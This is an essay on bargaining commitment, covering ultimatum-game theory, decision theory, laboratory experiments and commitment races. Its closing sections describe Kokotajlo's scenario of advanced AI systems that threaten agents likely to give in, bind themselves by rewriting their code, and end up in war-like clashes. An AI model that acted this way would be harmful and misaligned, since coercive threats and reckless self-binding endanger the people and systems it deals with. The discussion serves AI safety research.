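A single final offer leaves no time to build such a reputation. Suppose one worker in 100 would really refuse anything below 50, the rest would accept 10, and the employer can't tell them apart. He earns about 89 per worker by offering everyone 10 and 50 by offering everyone 50, so he offers 10. If he can tell them apart, he offers the stubborn worker 50 and the others 10. His forecast therefore helps the stubborn worker, but the others gain nothing by imitating her.

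### Letting someone else refuse

The worker can hire an agent whose incentives differ from hers. Suppose she pays him 5 coins if he agrees to a wage of 50 or more, and he owes her 5 if he agrees to less. If the employer offers 10, she would like to accept, but the agent loses 5 by accepting and nothing by refusing. The employer therefore has reason to believe the agent will refuse, so he offers 50. The worker keeps 45 after paying the agent, compared with 10 if she had negotiated herself.

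Some agents don't need a special contract to make their refusals credible. An agent with many other clients may refuse a poor deal because accepting too little would hurt his reputation. A computer program that rejects every offer below 50 has no interests, so the credibility of its refusal depends only on whether the employer can switch it off.

Delegation can fail if the worker and the agent can change their contract after they see the offer. If the employer offers 10, the worker could cancel the penalty and pay the agent 2 to accept. He would gain 2 and she would keep 8, so both would do better than with no deal. An employer who expects this will offer 10. The contract protects the worker only if there is no time to change it, or if changing it requires the consent of someone who would refuse.

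The worker could also change the agent's instructions secretly before the offer. Suppose the employer has seen a contract that rules out wages below 50, but can't see whether she has since told the agent to accept anything. If he offers 50, the secret change makes no difference. If he offers 10, perhaps because his budget is tight, the change gets her 10 coins that the agent would otherwise have refused. She can only gain from the change, so she makes it. An employer who understands this ignores the contract and offers 10.

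The result is different if he can forecast what the agent will actually accept, because softening the instructions may then lower his offer from 50 to 10. Suppose he would offer 10 in one case out of ten whatever the instructions were. Softening them gains her 10 coins in those cases, or 1 coin on average. In the other nine cases, it costs her 40 coins if he detects the change. She therefore does better to leave the instructions alone if he would detect a change more than about 3% of the time. His ability to detect a secret change helps her because it gives her a reason not to make one, so he has reason to believe that she hasn't.

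### Anger and evolved dispositions

A person may also refuse a low offer because it makes her angry. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argues that emotional dispositions can be useful even when acting on them leaves a person worse off at the time. In his example, a blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush helps a person in situations that require trust. People in his model develop tastes that bind them to actions that will later seem unattractive.

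Anger at a low offer fits this pattern. Acting on it costs the responder money, but a proposer who expects her anger will offer more. As with the blush, she benefits only if other people can tell that she is prone to anger.

In *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) showed that fair offers can evolve if proposers have some information about what a responder has accepted before. In their simulation, each individual has a usual offer as proposer and an acceptance threshold as responder. A proposer makes his usual offer unless he knows that the responder has accepted less, in which case he offers the lower amount. He also occasionally offers slightly less than usual, so others can keep learning which responders accept less. A responder who refuses still loses the amount offered, but accepting a low offer can now bring her more low offers.

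Akdeniz and van Veelen built a more general version of this model. They assume a fixed probability that a proposer knows the responder's threshold, without specifying how he learns it. They also give each individual a third trait, the highest threshold he will match if he knows it. In the original model, a proposer could offer less than his usual amount to a responder with a low threshold, but he never offered more to one with a high threshold. In the new version, he may lower or raise his offer, depending on how this trait evolves.

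In the simulation, individuals who earn more tend to have more offspring, who inherit their traits. In the main runs, each trait has a 1% chance of mutating at birth, and a mutation changes it by at most 10% of the pie.

A simplified example shows why thresholds rise. Suppose proposers have 100 coins to divide and see the responder's threshold 30% of the time. Those who see it offer exactly that amount, and the rest make offers spread evenly between 30 and 50.

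| Responder's threshold | Average if seen | Average if not seen | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 28 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 37 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

A responder with a threshold of 30 earns more than one with a threshold of 0 because she gets better offers when proposers see her threshold and loses nothing when they don't. Once most responders have a threshold near 30, a proposer who can't see a responder's threshold has a reason not to offer less. If proposers never saw thresholds, a responder with a threshold of 30 would earn no more than one who accepted everything, and would earn less whenever someone offered below 30.

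The simulations show the same effect. When proposers never see responders' thresholds, both thresholds and offers stay low. As the probability of seeing them rises, the average threshold rises, and so does the average offer from proposers who haven't seen their responder's threshold. If proposers always see it, responders get nearly everything. Proposers don't need to see thresholds often or perfectly, because even a modest tendency for tougher responders to get better offers can raise offers throughout the population.

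The probability of seeing a threshold would probably evolve too, because responders want to reveal high thresholds and hide low ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen leave this out of their model, but they cite experimental evidence that people can predict refusals from cues with some success, even when they know nothing about the other person's past. This evidence makes the assumption of partial visibility more plausible.

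### Why hidden thresholds fit the evidence worse

Some evolutionary models explain refusals without assuming that anyone benefits from being known to refuse. They rely on the proposer's mistakes costing more than the responder's. Suppose a proposer has 10 coins and offers 1 to a responder who would have accepted 2. Her refusal costs her 1 coin, but his low offer costs him the 8 coins he could have kept. Selection therefore eliminates low offers faster than refusals, and if mutations keep producing both, offers can settle above zero. John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson published a model of this kind in 1995, and David Rand and colleagues published another in 2013.

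Akdeniz and van Veelen found that the results of both models depend heavily on how mutations work. In the original versions, a mutant's offer or threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and the whole pie, so it averages half the pie. Since selection keeps most of the population well below that, mutations mostly push offers and thresholds upward. When Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed only small mutations, average offers and thresholds fell substantially.

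In the model by Rand and colleagues, weakening selection can raise average offers and thresholds to the levels seen in experiments. But this result is almost built into the model, since with no selection at all both traits would average half the pie. With weak selection and rare mutations, nearly everyone in a simulated population has the same traits at any given time, but those traits vary enormously over time. In experiments, people differ much more within populations than between them. Average offers and thresholds also move almost independently in the simulations, whereas real proposers tend to offer more where people refuse more.

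The most general problem with these models is the distribution of thresholds. They predict, as does the idea that responders refuse by mistake, that thresholds become steadily rarer as they get higher. But Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled data from eight experiments that recorded thresholds and found fewer below 25% of the pie than between 25% and 50%.

They also pooled 11 experiments in which responders answered actual offers. If responders were selfish but made mistakes, they would accept an offer of zero half the time and any positive offer more than half the time. Instead, responders accepted zero significantly less than half the time (p < 0.001) and refused low positive offers more often than they accepted them.

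This is good evidence against models in which refusing never benefits the refuser. It is weaker evidence for the model with visible thresholds, because the paper doesn't compare that model's predictions with the pooled data in the same way. Some other benefit of refusing could also produce the observed pattern.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

A responder who cares only about money might still refuse a low offer, depending on how she thinks about her choice. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, the rational act is the one with the best consequences. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies this theory to a game with $10 to divide. Once the proposer has offered $1, accepting makes the responder $1 richer, so it is the rational act. A proposer who knows she follows this theory offers her $1.

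Evidential decision theory recommends the same act. It favors the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, but she has already seen the offer, so her choice gives her no new evidence about it.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes an alternative that treats a decision as the output of a procedure and recommends the output with the best results, including its effects on anyone who predicts the procedure. If the proposer has an accurate model of how the responder decides, he will offer $1 if she would accept $1, and $9 if she would refuse anything less. She does better in the second case, so the theory recommends refusing $1.

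Yudkowsky calls this responder updateless, meaning that she chooses a policy for every possible offer and doesn't reconsider it when she sees the actual offer. She needs no contract or bet to bind her, because she does what she would have bound herself to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so under causal decision theory she shouldn't pay. If she knows she will follow that theory, she can't honestly promise, and the driver will probably leave her behind. Under functional decision theory she should pay, so the driver will probably take her.

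The theory also covers predictors who make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. Suppose this prediction is wrong for 0.09% of people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the victim should refuse even after receiving the threat. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she should pay.

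For the worker who can accept 10 or hold out for 50, the theory gives the same condition as for a binding commitment. She should refuse 10 if the employer would foresee her refusal more than 20% of the time.

But this holds only if the employer's forecast depends on how she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a predictor who models a person's reasoning from a mere correlation, such as the one between smoking and cancer when a medical condition makes both more likely. If the employer bases his forecast only on her age and her job, he would have offered 10 no matter how she made decisions, so under functional decision theory she should accept.

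### Is refusing after the offer simply a loss?

To a causal decision theorist, the worker is plainly making a mistake if she refuses the employer's offer of 10 coins, because nothing she does now can change it. She will have 10 coins if she accepts and none if she refuses, whatever he predicted and however he predicted it. People who refuse may get better offers on average, but she didn't get one. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, such problems unfairly punish rational people.

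A causal decision theorist can still agree that the worker should bind herself beforehand if she gets the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that the rational choice may change over time. On this view, it can be rational to commit to refusing, and also rational to accept later if you haven't committed.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to a policy, it is also rational to follow that policy predictably without being bound. Binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money, and a person who needs to bind herself will do worse whenever she cannot. They also object to comparing her choices while holding the prediction fixed, since this means imagining that an accurate predictor predicts her choice incorrectly.

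That second reply is less persuasive when the worker has already been offered 10, because the employer may have misjudged her. If so, refusing costs her 10 coins, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept such losses because the policy does better on average. Both sides can agree on which policy earns more, but they disagree about whether that gives her a reason to refuse now.

Functional decision theory also has an unsolved technical problem. Applying it requires working out what would happen if a fixed procedure produced a different output, which is a bit like working out what would follow if a correct sum had a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They argue that people already reason this way, roughly, when they consider how others will predict them.

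The proposer needs to know only what the responder will do, not which decision theory is right. If the responder believes in functional decision theory but would give in once she saw the money, an accurate predictor will make her a low offer. Yudkowsky and Soares note that computer programs are often easier to predict than people, so a program that follows the theory may benefit more easily from a policy of refusing low offers.

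People refuse offers partly as if they were choosing a policy. They are more willing to accept a low offer when the rules gave the proposer no other choice. Yudkowsky's responder would also accept that offer, because a policy of refusing couldn't have raised it. Akdeniz and van Veelen interpret similar evidence as support for their evolutionary explanation, since a disposition to refuse can improve an offer only if the proposer had a choice.

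Refusing every offer below $9 also works only if the proposer will give in. If he follows functional decision theory too, he has a reason not to be someone who pays $9 whenever a responder demands it. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has derived a formal solution for two such players, and suggests informally that the responder could refuse low offers with a chosen probability.

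## Experiments in which the proposer sees the threshold

In theory, a responder who visibly binds herself to refuse low offers should get better ones. Experimenters can test this by asking the responder for her acceptance threshold, showing it to the proposer before he makes his offer, and enforcing it, so that it becomes a commitment. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer doesn't see the threshold even if the experimenter asks for one.

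### Showing the proposer a binding minimum

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports this experiment with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each pair had 12 euros to divide in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner in each.

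Each participant played one of three versions. In the hidden version, the proposer didn't see the responder's threshold. In the visible version, he saw it before making his offer, and the responder could later raise it but not lower it. In the two-sided version, both players named a minimum share at the same time and then saw each other's number before the proposer made his offer.

If the players cared only about their own money, the proposer would keep all 12 euros in the hidden version. In the visible version, the responder would demand 10, leaving him the 2 euros he could get without her. The two-sided version should end the same way as the visible one if the proposer has any doubt about what she will demand, because he then does better by waiting for her number than by committing to his own.

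The table shows estimates for the end of the experiment, in euros.

| Version | Responder's minimum | Responder earns | Proposer earns | Agreement rate compared with hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | |
| Visible | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 | +21 points |
| Two-sided | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.1 | +26 points |

These figures come from regressions that treat a minimum of 6 as somewhere between 6 and 7, so the actual minimums averaged about half a euro less. The earnings figures for the two-sided version are also slightly too high, since they add up to more than 12.

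The most common commitment was half of the 12 euros, and no responder demanded 10. Still, responders set much higher thresholds when proposers would see them, even in the first round (p < 0.001). The gap widened over the rounds as hidden thresholds fell slightly and visible ones rose slightly.

By the late rounds, nearly all pairs in the visible and two-sided versions reached a deal, which implies that between a fifth and a quarter of pairs in the hidden version still did not. Each impasse wastes 10 euros, so pairs in the hidden version lost 2 to 2.5 euros on average. Responders gained about that much when proposers could see their thresholds. Proposers' earnings in the visible and two-sided versions did not differ significantly from those in the hidden version.

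In the earlier calculations with fixed thresholds, the proposer gained by avoiding refusals. In Jena, responders raised their thresholds once the proposer could see them, so that gain went to the responders.

### Why responders asked for half

Chlaß and Miettinen emphasize that responders in the visible version used their advantage less aggressively than proposers did in the hidden version. By the late rounds, about 80% of proposers in the hidden version tried to keep 7 euros or more, while about 80% of responders' commitments in the visible version were for 5 or 6 euros.

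The comparison changes if we count shares of the surplus instead of shares of the 12 euros. The proposer gets 2 euros without a deal, so the surplus is 10 euros, and a responder who gets 6 euros takes 60% of it. The average offer in the hidden version was about 40% of the 12 euros, or 4.80. That would leave the proposer with 7.20, a gain of 5.20, or 52% of the surplus. By this measure, responders with a visible commitment claimed at least as much as proposers usually do, although both claimed far less than a selfish opponent would have conceded.

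Demanding more than half would have been risky for a responder. If she could count on 6 euros, demanding 8 would raise her average earnings only if more than three quarters of proposers gave in, and demanding 10 only if more than 60% did. A proposer might well refuse out of resentment, even though refusing would cost him money.

Chlaß and Miettinen use a model of reciprocity to show how this could work. In the model, the proposer's attitude to the responder depends on the most he can still earn after her commitment. If that is more than 6 euros, he wishes her well. If it is exactly 6, he cares only about his own money. If it is less than 6, he wishes her ill, and each euro she gets bothers him as much as losing θ euros himself.

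Suppose θ is two thirds and she commits to demanding 7 euros. If he agrees, he gets 5 euros, but her 7 euros bother him as much as losing 4.67 euros would, so the deal is worth only 0.33 to him. He prefers an impasse, which gives him 2 euros and her nothing. Any demand above 6 euros fails, so she asks for 6. The same θ gives a responder in the hidden version a threshold of 4 euros, close to what Chlaß and Miettinen observed.

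They also suggest that people care about having as many real choices as the other side. The proposer can choose among many offers, while the responder can only accept or refuse, so he may feel that he owes her something. If she commits to a high threshold, he has fewer choices and that feeling weakens.

A test of moral reasoning that participants took after the game provides some support for this. In the visible version, proposers who relied more on ideas about equal rights kept less for themselves when the responder's commitment was low. The estimates imply that this effect disappeared by the time her commitment reached about 6 euros. But the analysis covers many moral and personal traits at once, so the result is only suggestive.

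Two other explanations fit the results less well. Inequality aversion alone doesn't explain why commitments were closer to half than proposers' offers were. Chlaß and Miettinen also consider a model in which players make mistakes, but costly ones less often. It predicts that responders in the two-sided version would demand more than proposers, who have no reason to commit. But nearly everyone ended up demanding 5 or 6 euros, and by the last round the two sides' demands were indistinguishable.

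### Delegates and the cost of backing down

The experimenters in Jena enforced every commitment. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024) in which responders instead decided how binding their commitments would be. Each responder chose a minimum acceptable offer and the cost she would pay for accepting less, and the proposer saw both before making his offer.

For example, suppose a responder demands 50 out of 100 coins and sets the cost of accepting less at 20. If the proposer offers 30, the responder still gains 10 by accepting, so her threat to refuse isn't credible. The lowest offer worth accepting is about 20. If she sets the cost at 50 or more, she can't gain by accepting less than 50.

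A high cost of backing down makes the responder's threat credible, and she pays it only if she backs down. Even so, responders often set the cost too low to bind themselves fully. Proposers conceded more when the commitment was credible.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the proposer could also commit, and responders made similar commitments whether or not they knew about his. In the Jena experiment, responders demanded about a third of a euro less when proposers could also commit. The results therefore conflict on whether the risk of clashing demands makes responders more cautious.

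A responder can also commit by hiring someone else to answer for her. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested this in an ultimatum game. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, either party benefited from using a delegate whose incentives the other side could see.

When the proposer couldn't observe the responder's delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers. This fits the argument that a contract with an agent offers little protection if the other side can't tell what the agent will accept. Some critics had claimed that a hidden contract can't work as a commitment, but Fershtman and Gneezy cite a 1997 model by Fershtman and Kalai in which it sometimes can.

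Proposers also got more when they used a delegate. Commitment doesn't explain this, since they could already make a final offer themselves. Responders may have been more reluctant to punish the proposer by refusing, because that would also hurt the delegate.

### When the proposer can choose whether to look

Proposers may choose not to see the threshold even when they can. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) let proposers decide whether to learn the responder's threshold for free before making an offer. The responder set the threshold at the same time, so the proposer couldn't influence it by declining to look. A proposer who only wants money should therefore look, and a responder who expects this should demand nearly everything.

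Over time, more proposers looked, and more of them used what they learned to maximize their earnings. But many chose not to look, and most of those who looked refused to offer more than half. These proposers would offer 20 out of 100 coins to a responder who would accept 20, but preferred an impasse to offering 70 to one who demanded it. Poulsen and Tan (2004) call this "self-serving fairness" in a working paper on the experiment.

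The option to look lowered proposers' earnings and raised responders', though by much less than predicted. It also led to more failed deals, unlike in Jena, where showing the threshold made deals more common. One likely reason is that responders didn't know whether the proposer would look, whereas in Jena they knew he would see their threshold. A responder who demanded 50 because she expected the proposer to look got nothing if he offered 40 without looking.

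*Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007) uses an evolutionary model to explain why proposers might keep looking at responders' thresholds even though doing so hurts proposers as a group. Each proposer benefits from knowing the threshold of the responder he meets. But the more reliable and cheaper this information is, the better tough responders do, and the larger the share responders get in the long run.

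People don't always avoid information when they bargain. *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* (Gehrig, Güth and Levinsky, 2003) found that participants in an ultimatum experiment with unknown outside options greatly overvalued information and acquired too much of it. Unlike a threshold, an outside option doesn't rise just because the other side can see it, so learning about it is less risky.

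### Committing not to look

A proposer who would be better off not knowing the responder's threshold has to show the responder that he doesn't know it. Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people understand this in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, using 254 participants in Copenhagen over 15 rounds.

The game is nearly the same as the number puzzle in which an AI predicts a human. Two players divide 100 points, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. The leader makes her demand first, and the follower may see it before making his own. If he does, he can only take what she has left him or leave both with nothing, much like a proposer who sees a binding threshold.

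In two of the four versions, the follower decided before the leader made her demand whether he would see it. She knew his decision in only one of these versions. If she knows that he won't see her demand, she can't expect him to adapt to a demand of 90, and an equal split is the obvious choice for both. If she doesn't know his decision, his ignorance can't influence her demand and only makes it harder for him to adapt. The table shows the averages.

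| Situation | Leader demands | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower always sees the demand | 60 | 49 | 35 |
| He chooses to look, and she knows | 63 | 46 | 31 |
| He chooses not to look, and she knows | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| He chooses not to look, and she doesn't know | 60 | 24 | 21 |

When the leader could see whether the follower had avoided the information, fewer than 40% of followers avoided it at first, but more than 85% did by the end. When the leader couldn't see this, only 18% avoided the information on average. Most people therefore learned, over several rounds, that ignorance helps only when the other side knows about it.

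A selfish follower who saw the leader's demand would accept a single point, so leaders could in theory have demanded 99. But in the version where followers always saw the demand, they often chose an impasse over a small share. About 22% did so when the leader demanded 65, 32% at 70, 35% at 75, and 70% at 80. Leaders therefore earned about 51 points on average when they demanded 65, 48 at 70, 49 at 75, and only 24 at 80. Those who demanded around 60 gave up little or nothing by not asking for more.

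### From a visible threshold to a predicted one

Responders might be able to demand more when the stakes are higher. In Jena, a proposer who refused a demand of 8 euros gave up only 2 euros. With 12,000 euros to divide and the other amounts scaled up in proportion, the same refusal would cost him 2,000 euros, and fewer proposers would probably give up that much to punish the responder. Evidence that people refuse less often when there is more money to divide supports this.

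The main participants in Jena and Copenhagen were university students or people recruited at a university. Kenyan farmers refused offers that many American students accepted, so the highest demand that proposers will meet may also differ between populations.

An accurate forecast might also have helped the Jena responders less than a visible commitment did. Their commitments were binding, so a responder who demanded 6 euros couldn't accept 5. Without a binding commitment, she would have had to turn down the 5 euros herself. In the hidden version, where a high threshold could not improve the offer, responders' thresholds averaged about 4 euros. A proposer who could predict those thresholds without the responders knowing could have offered about 4 euros on average and had every offer accepted.

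Responders stated their thresholds and the experimenters enforced them, so the experiments don't test whether people who know they are being predicted can follow through on a high threshold. Proposers might also react differently to a predicted threshold than to a stated demand. If they refuse high demands partly because they resent being told what to pay, they may resent a prediction less, and a responder who would refuse 6 euros might then get 7.

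## When both sides can commit: commitment races

A responder who commits to refusing low offers gains only if the proposer raises his offer in response, and he can try to prevent this with a commitment of his own. Suppose the worker produces 100 coins and would accept 10, and the employer can forecast whether she has committed to refusing anything below 50. He could commit to offering 10 regardless of his forecast. The table shows each side's payoff, hers first.

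| | He adapts to his forecast | He always offers 10 |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts 10 | 10, 90 | 10, 90 |
| She refuses anything below 50 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |

If the worker has already settled her policy, fixing the offer at 10 can't help him. If she accepts 10, he earns 90 whether or not he fixed the offer, and if she refuses it, he loses the 50 he would otherwise have earned. The same holds for proposers in the two-sided version of Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment. But if she learns of the fixed offer before settling her policy, she can only choose between 10 and nothing, so she accepts 10 and he gains 40 coins.

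He could also decline to forecast. If she knows he isn't forecasting, she has no reason to commit to 50. But he would lose the other benefits of forecasting. When thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 50, a perfect forecast raised his earnings from 50 to 75 coins per deal. He would be better off without it only if forecasting led responders to raise their thresholds above 50 on average.

Either answer works only if she learns of it in time, and it is harder for the better predictor to inform the other side. He can see her policy without her help, but she can't see his, so he has to prove to her that he will ignore his forecast, perhaps by publishing a pay scale he can't depart from.

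### What it means to commit first

The side that acts later can still commit first. Suppose the employer sets his wage budget on Monday, and the worker decides on Friday what she will accept. If he forecasts that she will refuse anything below 50 and so budgets 50, he has adapted to her, even though she decides later. If he instead fixes the wage at 10, and she works this out before Friday from what she knows of the firm, she adapts to him.

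In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this in terms of the order in which the parties learn about each other. Each party learns gradually while making its own choices, and it can adapt only to the commitments it already knows about. So a party can lose the advantage just by thinking carefully about the other side before deciding.

This gives each side a reason to avoid learning about the other. If a bargainer who cares only about the outcome learns that the other side has committed to taking 80 of 100 coins, his best option is to accept 20. If the other side had expected him not to find out, it might have asked for less. His ignorance helps only if the other side anticipates it, as with the Copenhagen players who chose not to see a demand.

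### A race between equals

Now suppose neither side can see what the other has done. Each side either commits to taking 80 of 100 coins or waits. If one commits and the other waits, the one who waited accepts the remaining 20. If both wait, they split the coins equally.

| | He commits to 80 | He waits |
|---|---|---|
| She commits to 80 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| She waits | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

This is a game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one side commits and the other waits, but the players cannot determine from the game alone which of them should give way.

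In the remaining equilibrium, each side commits with the same probability *p*. A player who commits expects 80(1 − *p*) coins, and one who waits expects 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6. Both sides then commit 36% of the time and get nothing, exactly one commits 48% of the time, and neither commits 16% of the time. Each side expects 32 coins, less than the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

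The size of the available commitment matters a great deal.

| Commitment | Each side commits | Impasse | Each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A larger demand brings in more when it succeeds and leaves less for a player who waits. Both effects make committing more attractive, so clashes become more common.

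If the employer can forecast whether the worker has committed, and she knows he can, the uncertainty disappears. She commits, he foresees it and waits, and she gets 80 coins to his 20. There is no impasse, but he would do better to convince her that he won't look at the forecast. That would return them to the game between equals, where he expects 32 coins. On average, he would gain 12 coins and she would lose 48, with the other 36 lost in impasses.

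### What the formal models assume

Economists have studied two-sided commitment since the 1950s, and their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about backing down. In the demand game that John Nash analyzed in 1953, both sides name a share at the same time and neither can back down. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Any pair of demands that exactly uses up the surplus is an equilibrium, so the game by itself doesn't predict who gets what.

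Nash obtained a single prediction by adding a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible. Suppose the players demand 70 and 30, and each extra coin either player demands lowers the chance of a deal by two percentage points. If the first player asks for one coin less, he gives up about 1 coin but gains 1.4 on average from the higher chance of a deal, so he lowers his demand. If the second player asks for one coin more, she gains almost 1 coin and loses only 0.6 on average from the lower chance of a deal, so she raises hers. They stop adjusting when both demand about 50.

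In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, players who have made incompatible demands can back down, but they incur a penalty for doing so. Each player learns their own penalty before deciding whether to back down, but doesn't know the other's. Dutta (2011), summarizing the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports that the two sides can fail to agree, and that every equilibrium involves some risk of failure when high penalties are unlikely.

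Failure can be unavoidable even when backing down is usually easy, as a simplified example shows. Suppose both sides have demanded 50 coins, and each has a 5% chance of finding that it can't back down. If one side raises its demand to 90, then 95% of the time it can still back down and get 50. In the other 5% of cases it is stuck, but the other side can give way 95% of the time, so the side that raised its demand gets 85.5 on average. Overall, it expects about 51.8 coins, which is more than 50. If both sides raise their demands for this reason, the demands clash, and occasionally neither side can back down. If each side instead had a 60% chance of being stuck, raising its demand to 90 would lower its expected payoff to about 42, so neither would do it.

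Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that both sides know what backing down would cost each of them. If their demands clash, they settle on a compromise that takes these costs into account. The model then has a single equilibrium, in which a player gets a larger share the more each further concession would cost her. For example, if each coin she concedes costs her an extra 2 coins, and each coin the other player concedes costs him an extra half a coin, she gets two thirds of the surplus. They reach a deal and neither has to back down, so commitment changes only how they divide the surplus.

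The most pessimistic results are in Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), where players can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. Two compatible moderate commitments, such as 50 and 50, can't be an equilibrium, because either side could wait, take the remaining 50, and save the cost. In the equilibria that remain, either one side takes everything or both commit at random and usually clash. In the random equilibrium, if committing costs 1 coin out of 100 and two players who both wait split equally, each commits to taking everything 98% of the time. They fail to agree 96% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1 coin.

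In the 2008 version, commitments can also fail to bind. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a player whose attempt fails is free to adapt. If the cost is small enough, both sides now try to claim everything, and they reach an impasse with probability *q*².

Committing to 50 or less is no better than waiting, and it costs something, so the remaining options are to wait or to demand more than 50. Two demands above 50 always clash, so the size of a player's demand matters only when the other side turns out to be uncommitted, and then it is best to demand 100. Trying to commit to 100 also beats waiting, since it wins a player 50 extra coins whenever her attempt succeeds and his fails, and it makes no difference when his succeeds. If *q* is 0.9, each side expects 9.5 coins before costs, and 81% of negotiations leave both sides with nothing.

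If the employer can see whether the worker's commitment has succeeded before he attempts his own, he no longer clashes with her, and there is no impasse. She expects 90.5 coins. He still expects 9.5, because the forecast affects his choice only when she has already claimed everything, and then he gets nothing whatever he does. So the worker gets all the surplus that clashes would have wasted, much as responders in Jena gained from fewer refusals. Declining to forecast wouldn't help this employer, because she would try to claim everything whether or not he could see whether she had succeeded.

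In other models, commitments are less permanent. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, the two sides first commit to incompatible demands and then wait until one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual deal. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the strength of a commitment depends on the demands. A moderate demand leaves the other side more room to back down, so it is harder for her to stay committed. Bargainers who know each other well agree immediately in this model, while others may lower their demands gradually.

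A bargainer's commitment is also weaker if the others can reach a deal without her. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can each declare a minimum share, which then binds with some probability. An equilibrium in which surplus is wasted always exists if agreement must be unanimous, but never if a majority is enough. A deal between one proposer and one responder needs both to agree, so it resembles the unanimous case.

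### Could AI systems commit too early?

Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems might get into such a race and lock themselves into a disastrous outcome. The argument applies to agents that choose only by future consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them, but it may not when the stakes are high enough.

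Such agents would do better as a group if they learned more about the world and each other before committing to anything. But each gains by committing while it still knows little, so it may settle its policy before it has thought of the ways this could go wrong. An agent that becomes updateless chooses its responses to every situation in advance, so it is in effect making many commitments at once.

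Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness. One uses Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

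These definitions agree when two parties divide coins that both value equally, but they can differ if one party can use only a limited number. Suppose there are 100 coins and B can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives each party 50. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each party two thirds of the most it could use, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to 117, and each regards the other as the bully. If A had committed to Nash and B to Kalai–Smorodinsky, 17 coins would have been left over.

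One objection is that people rarely ruin themselves over commitments, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit just by changing its code, and another system that could read the code would have reason to believe the commitment. Some systems might also be harder to retaliate against than people. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is likely.

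This kind of disaster requires both sides to commit without knowing what the other has done. If only one side predicts well, it can avoid a clash by forecasting the other's policy before settling its own. But a predictor that wants to avoid giving way might settle its policy before forecasting the other side's. People might then hold out for half because they expect the predictor to foresee it, when the predictor has already fixed a low offer they don't know about.

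### Do sensible agents give in?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only among agents that foolishly reward commitments. If someone committed to demanding $6 out of $10, he would accept with a probability just low enough that they could expect to earn no more than by asking for a fair $5. Committing earlier wouldn't help them. He was suspicious of any theory in which the first to commit gets $9, especially if it implies that the weaker reasoner should win.

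The puzzle in which a human writes 9 and an AI that predicts her writes 1 has that result. The AI could follow Yudkowsky's advice, since it only needs to know what she will write. But the policy protects the AI only if she knows that the AI will often refuse to adapt. She can't simulate the AI, so she might wrongly assume that it always gives in, write 9, and leave them both with nothing. To prevent this, the AI needs a reputation for following the policy or a way to show her that it does.

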